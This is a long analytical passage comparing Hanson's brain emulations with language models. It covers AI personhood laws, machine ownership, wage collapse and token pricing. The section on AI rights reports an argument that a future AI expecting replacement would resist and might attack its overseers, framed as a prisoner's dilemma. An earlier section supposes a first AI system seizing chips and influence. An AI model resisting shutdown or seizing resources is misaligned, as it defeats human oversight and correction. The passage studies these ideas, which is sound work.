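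This evidence is mainly about speed, and it doesn't settle whether progress would spread or stay local. If every leading company automates its research at about the same time, progress could be extremely fast without staying in one place. Theft could also spread progress. Lifland and colleagues expect that China could probably steal the training recipe for a superhuman AI researcher, and perhaps the weights.

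### A new method that needs few chips

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Steven Byrnes also argues for a local jump, but for a different reason. He expects language models to be replaced by a brainlike method that would learn from scratch, as DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero did, instead of starting by imitating people. Reaching human level would be the hard part, and a system that could do that could soon go beyond it.

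Byrnes guesses that getting from the first impressive results to superintelligence would take only 0 to 30 person-years of research. *AI 2027*, an earlier scenario from the AI Futures Project, assumed millions. The change would take at most two years, perhaps happening within one training run, and would not require AI to improve itself. He doubts the developers would release anything before then, since they would need little money for chips and could make the system much better with a few more weeks of work.

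Human derivation would do little to spread progress in this scenario, because the new system would not depend on imitating text or distilling a rival's answers. Byrnes still thinks training would be cheap enough for tens of thousands of groups around the world to use the method once it became known. He expects a local outcome anyway, because the first system could seize chips, money and influence before the second one was ready. That outcome depends on whether a lead of weeks would be enough. His guesses about computing and research time come from his theory of the brain, and no one has yet built a system that would test them.

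### Predictions that conflict

| View | What it predicts | What its opponents expect |
|---|---|---|
| Progress spreads (Hanson) | Runners-up speed up along with the leader, which sells its best systems because the revenue is too good to forgo | The leader keeps its best systems for its own research |
| One company automates its research first | The gap between its internal models and everyone else's keeps widening, even when rivals have as many chips | Leaks, hiring, distillation and similar discoveries keep closing the gap |
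| A new method replaces language models (Byrnes) | A small group with few chips overtakes the large companies within two years of its first impressive results | The large companies' chips, data and thousands of small improvements keep them ahead |

Public releases are only a partial test of the first two views, because the most important gap is between companies' unreleased models. METR has examined one company, Anthropic, from the inside. Repeating the same measurements at OpenAI and DeepMind every few months would show whether those companies were speeding up along with Anthropic or falling behind it. The measurements would not reveal in advance the jump Byrnes describes, which could begin with a small group that nobody was measuring.

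## Would the machine worker be a person or a product?

In Hanson's scenario, ems keep much of what they earn, and they own things, owe money and choose jobs. A language model's earnings go to whoever owns or operates it.

### Ems with debts and relatives

An em in *The Age of Em* remembers growing up, learning a trade and perhaps getting married. It can own property, sign contracts and borrow to pay for a new copy, which repays the loan from its earnings. If investors lend $1 million to retrain an em for another trade, and the em then makes 1,000 copies, each copy starts work owing $1,000 plus interest.

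All the copies of one original human form a clan. Hanson expected clans to finance training, share legal liability and represent their members in politics, because copies know and trust one another unusually well. A clan could also bargain with employers for its members. Hanson thought ems could limit competition over pay somewhat, though less than they would like.

He did not expect a copy made for a short task to resist being ended. Reason's review, *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, describes ending such copies as a huge potential source of conflict, since each would be a fully aware person.

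### Would ems be slaves?

Bryan Caplan (2016) predicted that a large majority of brain emulations, or ems, would be "effectively slaves", because most people would not regard them as human and the first owners would choose both whom to copy and the conditions the copies woke up in. Employers usually pay workers to do well partly because they don't know how much those workers can do, and copying would remove that reason. An owner could run a few dozen copies under threat of death, record their best performance, and demand the same from all the others.

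Hanson replied in the Overcoming Bias post *The Future of Slavery* that slavery bundles the rights to control a person's pain, actions and income, and that owners have divided these rights in several ways. Full control, backed by threats of pain, suited rowing a galley or picking cotton. In jobs that need judgement, owners often let slaves decide the details and keep some of the income. In a third arrangement, the worker owes a debt but otherwise chooses where to live and work. In a fourth, the worker or their friends buy the rights back. Hanson expected full control to be inefficient in most em jobs, because most would be complex, and wrote that debt "should be good enough".

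He also pointed out that the first ems would be scans of successful volunteers, in a world that forbids slavery. But he conceded that copies of a single enslaved em could fill a slave sector if the law allowed it.

Hanson's history was less reliable than his economics. In *Robin Hanson on Slavery* (2016), the economic historian Bradley Hansen objected that some of Hanson's statements were wrong, including one that slaves made up about 10 percent of the population in the American South. In the 1860 census, the figure for the slave states was about a third. Caplan objected on Econlib that the research showing pain motivates people badly is mostly about workers who are free to quit, so it is weak evidence about workers who are not.

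Ems' speed would make them hard for humans to supervise. Peter McCluskey, commenting on Caplan's post, noted that if a human owner checked on ordinary ems once a day, a few years would pass for the ems between checks. Owners would need em overseers, who might sympathise with the workers.

Pay matters too, because an owner can take only what a free worker would have kept:

owner's gain = (free worker's pay − upkeep) − cost of guarding − output lost to poor motivation

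If free ems earn 50 percent more than their upkeep, a slave owner can spend a lot on guards and still profit. If they earn only 1 percent more, spending 2 percent of upkeep on guards makes slavery unprofitable. So slavery would be most tempting early on, while ems were scarce and well paid.

Much of Hanson's analysis would still hold if Caplan were right, because em cities, fast growth and huge numbers of copies follow from cheap copying, whoever owns the copies. Hanson's chapters on careers, clans, retirement and em politics depend much more on ems having their own income and choices.

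### A model as company property

No language model legally receives an income. The company that trained it controls the weights, mainly by keeping them secret and setting terms for their use. Customers pay by the token or by subscription, start a session when they have work, and stop it when they like. If the company has published the weights, whoever runs the model keeps the income from it.

If lawmakers wanted machine workers to be paid, it would also be hard to say who the worker is. Suppose a company has loaded 1,000 copies of a model's weights onto its chips. Each copy handles 100 conversations at once, producing the next token for all of them together. Customers have ordered 20,000 jobs, and in each job a lead agent has started four helpers.

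| What we count | Number of "workers" |
|---|---|
| Trained models | 1 |
| Characters (the Assistant) | 1 |
| Loaded copies of the weights | 1,000 |
| Jobs under way | 20,000 |
| Running conversations | 100,000 |

A conversation, a set of weights and the Assistant character would each make a poor property owner. A conversation may last only ten minutes, so it cannot take on a ten-year lease. The weights last longer, but if they were the legal party and 100,000 conversations ran on them, a debt from one conversation would fall on the other 99,999, which had no record of it. The Assistant is not tied to one set of weights, because the company may replace the weights and keep the name, and the same weights can also play other characters.

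Ems are easier to count than language models. Each em has its own memories and needs its own record of its simulated brain, which changes as it learns. Counting is harder when an em plumber splits into a thousand copies every morning, but we can still say which copy did which job and which one will remember the day.

### Firms staffed by copies

In *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), Dwarkesh Patel described what a business could do with such workers. Companies today struggle to hire and train good people, but a company whose best engineer was an AI could make as many copies of that engineer, with all its judgement and unwritten knowledge, as its chips could run. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, cannot personally oversee some 200,000 employees, but copies of an AI chief executive could replace the middle managers, review every piece of code and answer every customer.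 The copies could pass what they learned back to a central version.

Patel also expected automated firms to evolve faster than human ones, because they could copy their entire staff into a new branch, while a successful human company can't reproduce the culture and know-how behind its success. An automated firm would resemble Shulman's superorganisms, though Patel's copies work together because the firm owns them rather than out of loyalty.

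A staff of copies would share the same blind spots. If ten independent reviewers each miss a flaw 20 percent of the time, all ten will miss it about once in ten million cases. If the ten are copies that always make the same judgement, they will all miss it one time in five. Different instructions and random variation between sessions would help somewhat, and the firm could hire a rival's model as a reviewer. Current models also do not keep learning on the job, so there is less unwritten knowledge to copy than Patel's example requires.

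### Laws against AI personhood

Several American states, beginning with Idaho, have ruled out treating these systems as persons. Idaho's statute, *Personhood Status* (2022), denies personhood to artificial intelligence, animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements". In Utah, *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) forbids government bodies to grant or recognise legal personhood for AI, weather or plants. The Utah Code (2024) defines legal personhood to include the rights of persons "other than an individual", so the ban covers the kind of status a corporation has as well as the kind a human has.

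Tennessee followed in April 2026. According to the legislation tracker FastDemocracy, "person" in the state's code no longer covers artificial intelligence, algorithms, software, computer hardware or any type of machine. In Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026), the bill's sponsors cited a company that had appointed an AI-powered robot as chief executive and a Wyoming candidate who had tried to run an AI for office.

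Other states have proposed more than they have passed:

| State | Proposal | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ohio | AI may not own property, marry or serve as a company officer or manager | Three committee hearings in autumn 2025 |
| Missouri | Similar to Ohio's | Bill introduced |
| Oklahoma | No legal personhood for AI | Passed the House 94 to 2, but did not become law |
| Kentucky | AI is not a person, nor a shield from criminal liability | Announced in September 2026 |

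The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) counts at least nine states with such laws or bills and lists North Dakota among those that have enacted a ban. But Liebman's *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (2026) explains that the state's legislators removed the ban before passing the bill, leaving only a general definition of "person". Trau's *Ohio likely won’t pass AI regulations before year ends* (2026) reported that Ohio lawmakers were unlikely to pass any substantial AI regulation before their December deadline.

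The Ohio General Assembly's bill, *H. B. No. 469*, would give ownership of anything an AI system produces or manages to "the person responsible for the AI system's development, deployment, or operation". Those could be three different parties. If a designer uses one company's model through another company's app to make a valuable logo, the bill does not settle which of them owns it. It is clearer about harm. The owner or user would be responsible, and the developer would be liable for defects.

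Legislators mostly want to stop companies from blaming their software. The Regulatory Review's article accepts that aim but objects that none of the laws expires or requires a review as the science changes. It suggests requiring legislators to renew such a ban after ten years. The laws also conflate having legal rights with being conscious, though a corporation can own a building without being conscious.

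Corporations may offer a way around the bans. Liebman notes that Idaho and Utah still treat companies as legal persons, and cites Linda Halsey's argument that Idaho's ban conflicts with the status of "autonomous corporations" run by AI. Such a company would own the money, and the AI would decide how to spend it. Ohio's bill would make this harder by voiding any appointment of an AI as a director or manager, which would also rule out Patel's automated managers.

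These laws would probably apply to ems as well, since an em is software and Tennessee's definition excludes software. The volunteers in Hanson's scenario expect their copies to wake up in a society that forbids slavery, but a Tennessee court could find that a copy was not a person. Legislators reacting to chatbots may have made Caplan's forecast for ems a little more likely.

### When an agent buys something

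An AI agent can already make a purchase that binds someone. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999 that 49 states have adopted, two programs can form a contract even if no person looks at the terms. The parties to the contract are the people or companies using the programs. The law is less clear when an agent misunderstands its user and buys the wrong thing. A court might have to decide how much authority the user gave the agent and whether the seller should have noticed the mistake.

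Companies have had little success treating their software as a separate party. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected Air Canada's suggestion that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom the chatbot had misinformed about a discount.

Payment systems follow the same principle. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, has the user sign a digital mandate, for example to buy two concert tickets for up to $200. The seller can check the signature before accepting the agent's order. A cryptocurrency wallet gives an agent more freedom, because whoever has the secret key can spend the money and no bank has to accept the agent as a customer. But the agent still does not legally own the money, and its operator can switch it off and keep the key.

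### The case for letting AI systems own things

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that treating advanced AI as property is dangerous. They mean future systems that pursue their own long-term goals, some of which people will not share. A company whose system shared 40 percent of its goals would want to replace it with one that shared 80 percent. The system would expect this and have reason to resist, which would give people more reason to act first.

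The table gives made-up payoffs for such a conflict, with the humans' payoff first and the AI's second. Attacking means trying to destroy or permanently disable the other side.

| | AI keeps the peace | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Humans keep the peace | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Humans attack | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The AI and the people who could shut it down are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and each gets 1 instead of the 3 it would have had if neither attacked. Threatening the AI with punishment changes little, because it already expects to be shut down. A promise never to shut it down would be hard to believe, because people could break it later. A peace treaty would have the same defect, since nobody would be left to enforce it after a successful attack.

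Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the right to make contracts, hold property and sue for damages. Each bargain would be small enough for ordinary courts to enforce. An AI might develop a drug in exchange for computing time that it could use as it liked. Suppose a year of such trade is worth 0.7 to each side, and each values next year's trade at 90 percent of this year's. The total value of continued trade is then

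0.7 / (1 − 0.9) = 7

Mutual peace is now worth 3 + 7 = 10 to each side, while a successful attack is still worth 5. If *p* is the chance that the other side keeps the peace, then keeping it is the better choice when

10*p* > 5*p* + 1 × (1 − *p*)

which holds whenever *p* is above one in six. Peace is not guaranteed, because a side that is sure of being attacked should still attack. But it no longer requires either side to act against its own interests.

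The argument is weakest if AI becomes so capable that people have little to sell it. If an AI could take everything without risk, and its payoff from attacking rose from 5 to 20, the dilemma would return. Salib and Goldstein reply that people may have something to trade for longer than many expect, because even an AI that is better at everything gains by concentrating on what it does best. They accept that these rights would not solve every problem. Property could also make an attack easier, since an AI could use honestly earned savings to buy chips or hire people.

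Developers might object as well. AXRP's *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025), a podcast interview, discusses whether companies could profit from building AIs with rights. One way might be Hanson's debt arrangement, in which the AI would repay its training costs out of its earnings. The interview also covers the counting problem of how to tell one AI from another. To enforce a contract, a court must know whether the party is a conversation, a set of weights or a character.

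The proposal also assumes that the AI wants something and will behave differently to get it. Zhou and Ackerman's experiments give some reason to doubt this of current models, which wrote no better when success would bring about an outcome they had ranked highly. In Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing*, Salib and Goldstein also argue on economic grounds that AIs' lack of property and contract rights would hold back growth. That argument also depends on workers responding to incentives, as ems would because the people they were copied from did.

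### What changes with the owner

| | Em that owns itself | Em that someone else owns | Language model in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides how many copies run? | The em, its clan and its lenders | The owner | The operator and paying customers |
| Who saves and invests? | The em and its clan | The owner | The company and its shareholders |
| Who can refuse work? | The em | Nobody, short of sabotage | The model can decline, but its developer can train it not to |
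| Who gains from growth? | Ems and human investors | The owner | Shareholders, chip makers and customers |

Owners would run another copy whenever it earned more than it cost. An em deciding whether to copy itself might also consider whether the copy's life would be worth living. Hanson thought this would make less difference than it seems, because a few ems willing to copy themselves freely could fill the whole market. Other ems' reluctance would affect which ems did the work more than the total number of workers.

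The right to refuse matters in a similar way. Caplan wrote in another post for Econlib (2016) that workers' "credible threat to quit" has massive effects on who gets the income. An em can threaten to leave for another employer, though the threat is weak if a willing copy can replace it the same day. A language model can't leave for another employer. In 2025 Anthropic gave some Claude models the ability to end abusive conversations, but the company could remove it.

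Saving determines who owns the economy in the long run. People own everything when the first em wakes up, and Hanson expected them to live comfortably on their investments. Suppose that ems then supply a fraction *s* of all new investment. After the economy has doubled *n* times, their share of its wealth is

ems' share = *s* × (1 − 1/2ⁿ)

If *s* is 50 percent, ems own a quarter of everything after one doubling of the economy and 49 percent after six. Six doublings take half a year if the economy doubles every month, but would take about 90 years at today's pace. Ems could save this much only if they earned well above their upkeep. If people owned the ems, *s* would be zero and people would keep all the wealth.

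Caplan therefore saw Hanson's future as very good news for biological humans. He thought ems would dominate them no more than employees dominate shareholders. Hanson answered in the comments on Econlib that stockholders often have little control over the companies they own. Caplan was also treating humanity as a single rich shareholder. A person who owned no part of the machines, whether they were ems or language models, would gain only from cheaper goods, public spending or other people's generosity.

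## Would competition push machine labour down to subsistence pay?

Hanson expected competition to push an em's pay down to a subsistence wage, just enough to cover its hardware, energy and upkeep. His argument relies mainly on cheap copying. As long as a copy earns more than it costs to run, someone can profit by making another. Each new copy makes that kind of labour more plentiful, so employers can offer less for it. Copying stops when pay falls to the cost of running a copy.

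Suppose an em costs $2 an hour to run, and a person with the same skills earns $40. These numbers are made up, and so is this rule for how pay responds to extra workers:

pay per hour = $40 / √(number of workers in millions)

| Workers | Pay per hour | Profit on one more copy | Combined pay per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | $40 | $38 | $40 million |
| 4 million | $20 | $18 | $80 million |
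| 16 million | $10 | $8 | $160 million |
| 100 million | $4 | $2 | $400 million |
| 400 million | $2 | $0 | $800 million |

Each worker earns a twentieth of the original pay, but together they earn twenty times as much. If the running cost then halves to $1, copying resumes until there are 1.6 billion workers, each earning $1 an hour. People with the same skills have to accept the same pay or find other work.

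Ems' pay would fall this way whether they were free or owned. Hanson (1998) told a questioner on a mailing list that he had not assumed machine slavery, so ruling it out would not change his results. A free em that had borrowed to pay for its own creation would owe its lender roughly what an owner would have taken.

Today's chips are far too expensive to run an em for $2 an hour. In October 2026, companies paid about $2.74 an hour to rent an H100, an Nvidia AI chip, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). An H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second. Sandberg and Bostrom's level 4 emulation needs 10¹⁸, or about 1,000 H100s, which would cost about $2,700 an hour. If computing prices halved every two years, that cost would fall to $2 an hour in about 21 years.

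### Hanson's growth model

Hanson set out a formal version of the argument in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001). It covers any machine that can do people's jobs, whether or not it is an em. In the simplest version,

output = A × Lᵅ × Kᵝ × Mᵞ

L is labour, M is ordinary computers, K is all other capital, including factories and education, and A is the general level of technology. Each exponent shows how strongly output responds to that input. If α is 0.25, for example, 1 percent more labour raises output by about 0.25 percent. L includes both human and machine workers, so the model treats them as interchangeable.

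While computers are expensive, nobody builds machine workers, and human wages rise with output per person. Once machine workers can pay for themselves, investors keep building them until

annual pay = price of the computer × (interest rate + rate at which computer prices fall)

The fall in prices matters because a computer bought today will be cheaper next year. If the computer costs $20,000, interest is 10 percent and computer prices fall at 35 percent a year, a machine worker has to earn $9,000 a year to cover the interest and the computer's loss in value. If the computer's price halves, pay halves too.

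For his main example, Hanson assumed that the human population grew by 1.5 percent a year and technology by 1 percent. Computer prices halved every two years, a continuous rate of about 34.7 percent. He set α, β and γ at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.02. The economy's growth rate before and after machine workers is then

before = (0.01 + 0.25 × 0.015 + 0.02 × 0.347) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.02) ≈ 4.3% a year

after = (0.01 + 0.27 × 0.347) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.27) ≈ 45% a year

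Machine workers would let the supply of labour grow as fast as investors can buy computers, which keep getting cheaper, rather than only as fast as the human population. More output also pays for more machine workers, who produce still more output. In Hanson's model, total output therefore doubles about every 18 months, or in less than six months when he raises the exponents by a fifth.

The next table follows the main example from a point when machines already do most of the work.

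| Years later | Total output | Pay per worker | Number of workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2.5 times | 1/2 | 4.9 times |
| 4 | 6.1 times | 1/4 | 24 times |
| 6 | 15 times | 1/8 | 119 times |

Pay collapses during the boom because the number of workers grows much faster than output.

The model assumes that factories can produce new computers instantly and that nothing wears out. To argue that such rapid growth was plausible, Hanson cited his own projection from historical trends, which gave a median date of about 2025 for the economy to start doubling every one or two years. In 2025, world output was still growing by only a few percent a year. The monthly doubling in *The Age of Em* is much faster than either rate he calculated here.

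### The falling price of a token

In 2025, Epoch AI measured how quickly the price of a given level of language model performance had fallen. The price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions had fallen 40-fold each year. Across six benchmarks, the yearly fall ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold, but the fastest falls were recent, and Epoch was unsure that they would last. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimated a slower fall of about 5-fold to 10-fold a year. Even that is much faster than the 1.4-fold yearly fall in computer prices in Hanson's example, because developers have improved the models as well as the chips.

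Customers often buy a better model instead of paying less for the same performance. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, found that token prices had fallen about 600-fold since 2020. Prices halved every 1.1 years for the cheapest tier of models and every 1.55 years for the middle tier, but flagship prices did not fall steadily.

Average prices for using language models fell steeply in 2026. Silicon Data's *LLM Token Expenditure Index (SDLLMTK)* combines the prices of leading and open-weight models. *The AI boom has a new complication* (Phillips, 2026) reports that the index dropped below $1 per million tokens in October, 54 percent below its peak in late May. The average price on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, fell by 84 percent between early January and late November, according to its *State of AI 2026* (OpenRouter, 2026).

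Some of this decline came from changes in what customers bought. Many switched to cheaper open-weight models. They also used more agents, which send the same instructions and files back to the model at every step. Providers can store this repeated text and charge about an eighth as much for it as for new input. The average price of a token can therefore fall even if no company changes its prices.

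A task's cost is the number of tokens it uses times the price per token, so the cost can rise while token prices fall. The table compares requests from people and agents on OpenRouter.

| | Person's request | Agent's request |
|---|---|---|
| Average tokens, October | 3,500 | 86,200 |
| Price per million tokens, week of November 9 | $0.41 | $0.12 |
| Approximate cost | $0.0014 | $0.0103 |

The agent's tokens cost less than a third as much each, but each request costs about seven times as much, and the agent may make dozens or hundreds of requests to finish a task. From early January to late November, the number of tokens that OpenRouter customers paid for rose 52-fold, and their spending rose 8.4-fold.

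Monthly growth in spending slowed sharply towards the end of that period, from 40 percent in October to 8 percent in November, according to EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026). Paid use rose 79 percent in November, but a 39 percent fall in the average price offset most of that increase.

Cheap tokens don't guarantee cheap labour, because some of the work fails. In the July round of the freelance tests, Claude Fable 5 could spend up to $150 on each project, and clients would have accepted 16.1 percent of its work. If it had always spent the full amount, each acceptable project would have cost about $930. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours, which would cost $460 at $40 an hour. Epoch AI argues that the cost of any fixed ability is usually high only at first and then falls quickly.

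### Who keeps the margin?

Competition should push the price of a language model's work towards its running cost, as it would for a brain emulation. The number of companies running models on OpenRouter rose from 78 to 131 in a year. OpenAI and Anthropic have also cut prices to win market share, as Phillips (2026) reports in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*.

An em that owns itself has to pay its running costs from its wages. At $2 an hour it can just cover them, and at $1.90 it gradually goes into debt. A language model's owner pays its running costs, so if the price of the model's work falls to that level, the owner loses the profit margin.

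A single seller could stop the price falling that far by limiting the number of copies. In the earlier example, a company that owned the only suitable worker would make the most profit, $200 million an hour, by running 100 million copies and charging $4 an hour for each. With 400 million copies, the price would fall to $2 and the company would make no profit.

Companies also need some margin to pay for training. If a model costs $1 billion to train and serves a quadrillion tokens before a better one replaces it, the company has to charge $1 per million tokens above the running cost to break even. That margin alone is about equal to the average price in October. Making the first em would be expensive too, but its owners could spread the cost over decades of work, whereas a language model may be out of date within months.

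Sellers of the best models still charge much more than their cheapest rivals. In late November, open-weight models handled 78 percent of the tokens on OpenRouter, but closed models accounted for nearly three-quarters of the spending. Buyers therefore paid roughly ten times as much per token for closed models, though some of those models also cost more to run.

Anthropic's prospectus for its planned share sale gives some idea of its margins. Palazzolo, in *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*, highlights a margin of 85 percent. If this is what remains of each sale after the cost of running the model, customers pay nearly seven times that cost. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reports a net loss of $80.7 billion. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, explains that the loss came from revaluing notes as the company's shares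 rose, and that the company had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year. Anthropic has also committed to buying roughly $800 billion of computing, so investors could still get a poor return despite a high margin on each token.

When chips are scarce, their owners can take the margin instead. Suppose employers will pay $10 for an hour of machine work that costs $2 to run. If many companies have equally good models but there are too few chips, the companies will bid up chip rents until the extra $8 goes to the chips' owners. If chips are plentiful and only one company has a good model, that company keeps the $8. Scarce chips would not make ems richer, because the higher rent would add to their cost of living. In his growth model, Hanson leaves out such shortages by assuming factories can produce computers instantly.

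The evidence on chip supply in late 2026 is mixed. Renting a B200, a newer Nvidia chip, at short notice cost 28 percent more in November than in May, according to TMTPost's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*. The price of two-year contracts rose only 14 percent, which suggests that customers expected the shortage to ease. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus in recent weeks.

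Supply is also growing quickly. The largest American cloud companies are on track to invest $800 billion in 2026, and Goldman Sachs expects them to invest $1.1 trillion in 2027. OpenRouter handled 5.4 trillion tokens in the first week of December 2025 and 250 trillion in the last full week of November 2026. Agents' share of those tokens rose from 19 to 79 percent, so their weekly use grew nearly 200-fold. OpenRouter is only part of the market, and much of this was repeated text that costs little to process, but a machine workforce can clearly grow far faster than a human one.

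### A limit on human wages

An employer has no financial reason to pay a person more than a machine would cost for the same work. Outside the Beltway quotes an economic analysis that treats the price of running an AGI as an upper limit on wages, which falls as technology improves. In terms of computing,

highest wage = chip-hours needed to do an hour of the person's work × rent per chip-hour

If a machine needs 20 chip-hours, at $2.74 each, to do an hour of a person's work, the person can charge up to about $55 an hour. If better software cuts this to two chip-hours, the limit falls to $5.48, and if chip rents then doubled, it would rise only to about $11. This limit doesn't apply to work that machines can't do.

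The economics writer Noah Smith argues in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* that people could keep well-paid jobs even if AI were better at everything, because computing power used for one job is not available for another. If a chip can earn $500 an hour in drug research, its owner will not use it for bookkeeping that pays $40. The argument depends on computing remaining scarce compared with the useful things it could do. Even then, human wages might not cover food and rent, because demand from data centres and factories could raise the price of energy and land.

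Pascual Restrepo reaches a similar limit in a chapter of *The Economics of Transformative AI*, edited by Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek (2026). He assumes that computers can do all economically valuable work. As computing expands, machines take over everything essential to growth, though people may keep some inessential jobs. Wages settle at the value of the computing needed to replace the worker, and labour's share of income tends towards zero. Workers might still earn a reasonable wage while the owners of computers became far richer. In Hanson's model, by contrast, pay keeps falling because the machines that could replace each worker keep getting cheaper.

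In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh model machines that gradually learn more complex tasks. Wages in their model may rise forever if people can always do enough tasks that are still too complex for machines. But if the complexity of human work has a limit, wages collapse once machines reach it. They can fall earlier if automation outpaces investment in the equipment that makes workers productive. Trammell and Korinek's survey of such models, *Economic growth under transformative AI* (2020), describes its subject as a "vast range of possibilities".

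Hanson also considered an exception, in which some customers might pay extra for a human waiter or nurse. If such work kept labour's exponent at 0.05 rather than zero, output would double every 27 months instead of every 18, and human wages would rise with it. Cutting the exponent from 0.25 to 0.05 would first reduce wages by four-fifths at any given level of output, but at the model's growth rate they would recover in about five and a half years.

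So far, machines that match people on tests have not necessarily lowered those people's pay. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists. A year later, AI systems were beating radiologists on some benchmarks, but by 2025 demand for radiologists and their wages were at record highs. Hospitals still needed doctors to handle unusual cases and take legal responsibility. In late 2026, freelance projects on Upwork that involved AI had larger budgets.

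These cases are consistent with Hanson's model, in which wages rise while machines do a minority of jobs and fall only after machines do most of them. In one of his examples, machines go from doing 25 percent of job types to 75 percent in four years, so high wages today are weak evidence about wages after such a change.

### Would language models make the economy Malthusian?

In 1798 Thomas Malthus argued that population tends to grow until most people have barely enough to live on. Hanson applied this reasoning to machine workers of any kind. In *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence* (1998), he described his model as covering "uploads or AIs", and in a 2001 paper he called a Malthusian analysis "appropriate" once computers do most jobs. Neither mentions language models, but the argument applies to any that could fully replace workers, because companies would keep adding copies until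 each earned only its running cost.

Hanson discussed a return to a Malthusian world in a 2024 episode of *The Cognitive Revolution*, where he also compared ems with language models. In a later interview with Info-Tech Research Group, he said that capitalism, money and trade would last indefinitely. He still expects owners of copyable workers to compete in a world run by AI, and his argument rests on that competition.

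One objection is that falling pay per machine worker doesn't necessarily make anyone poor. For a brain emulation, subsistence pay would mean having no savings and living under the threat of being switched off. Language models don't depend on wages in this way, and cheaper work from them leaves customers better off. Even in Hanson's model, if people keep a constant share of the capital, income per human can rise quickly, and average income falls only when machines are counted as part of the population.

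Another objection is that governments could limit copying, though Hanson assumed that they mostly would not. Limits in one country would do little to hold up pay if copies abroad could sell their work there, so countries would have to agree on limits. They could enforce such an agreement more easily by controlling chips than by counting copies, because every em or language model needs hardware and few factories make advanced chips. If the limits worked, machine labour would sell for more than its basic running cost, but most of the difference would go to the owners of the permitted chips.
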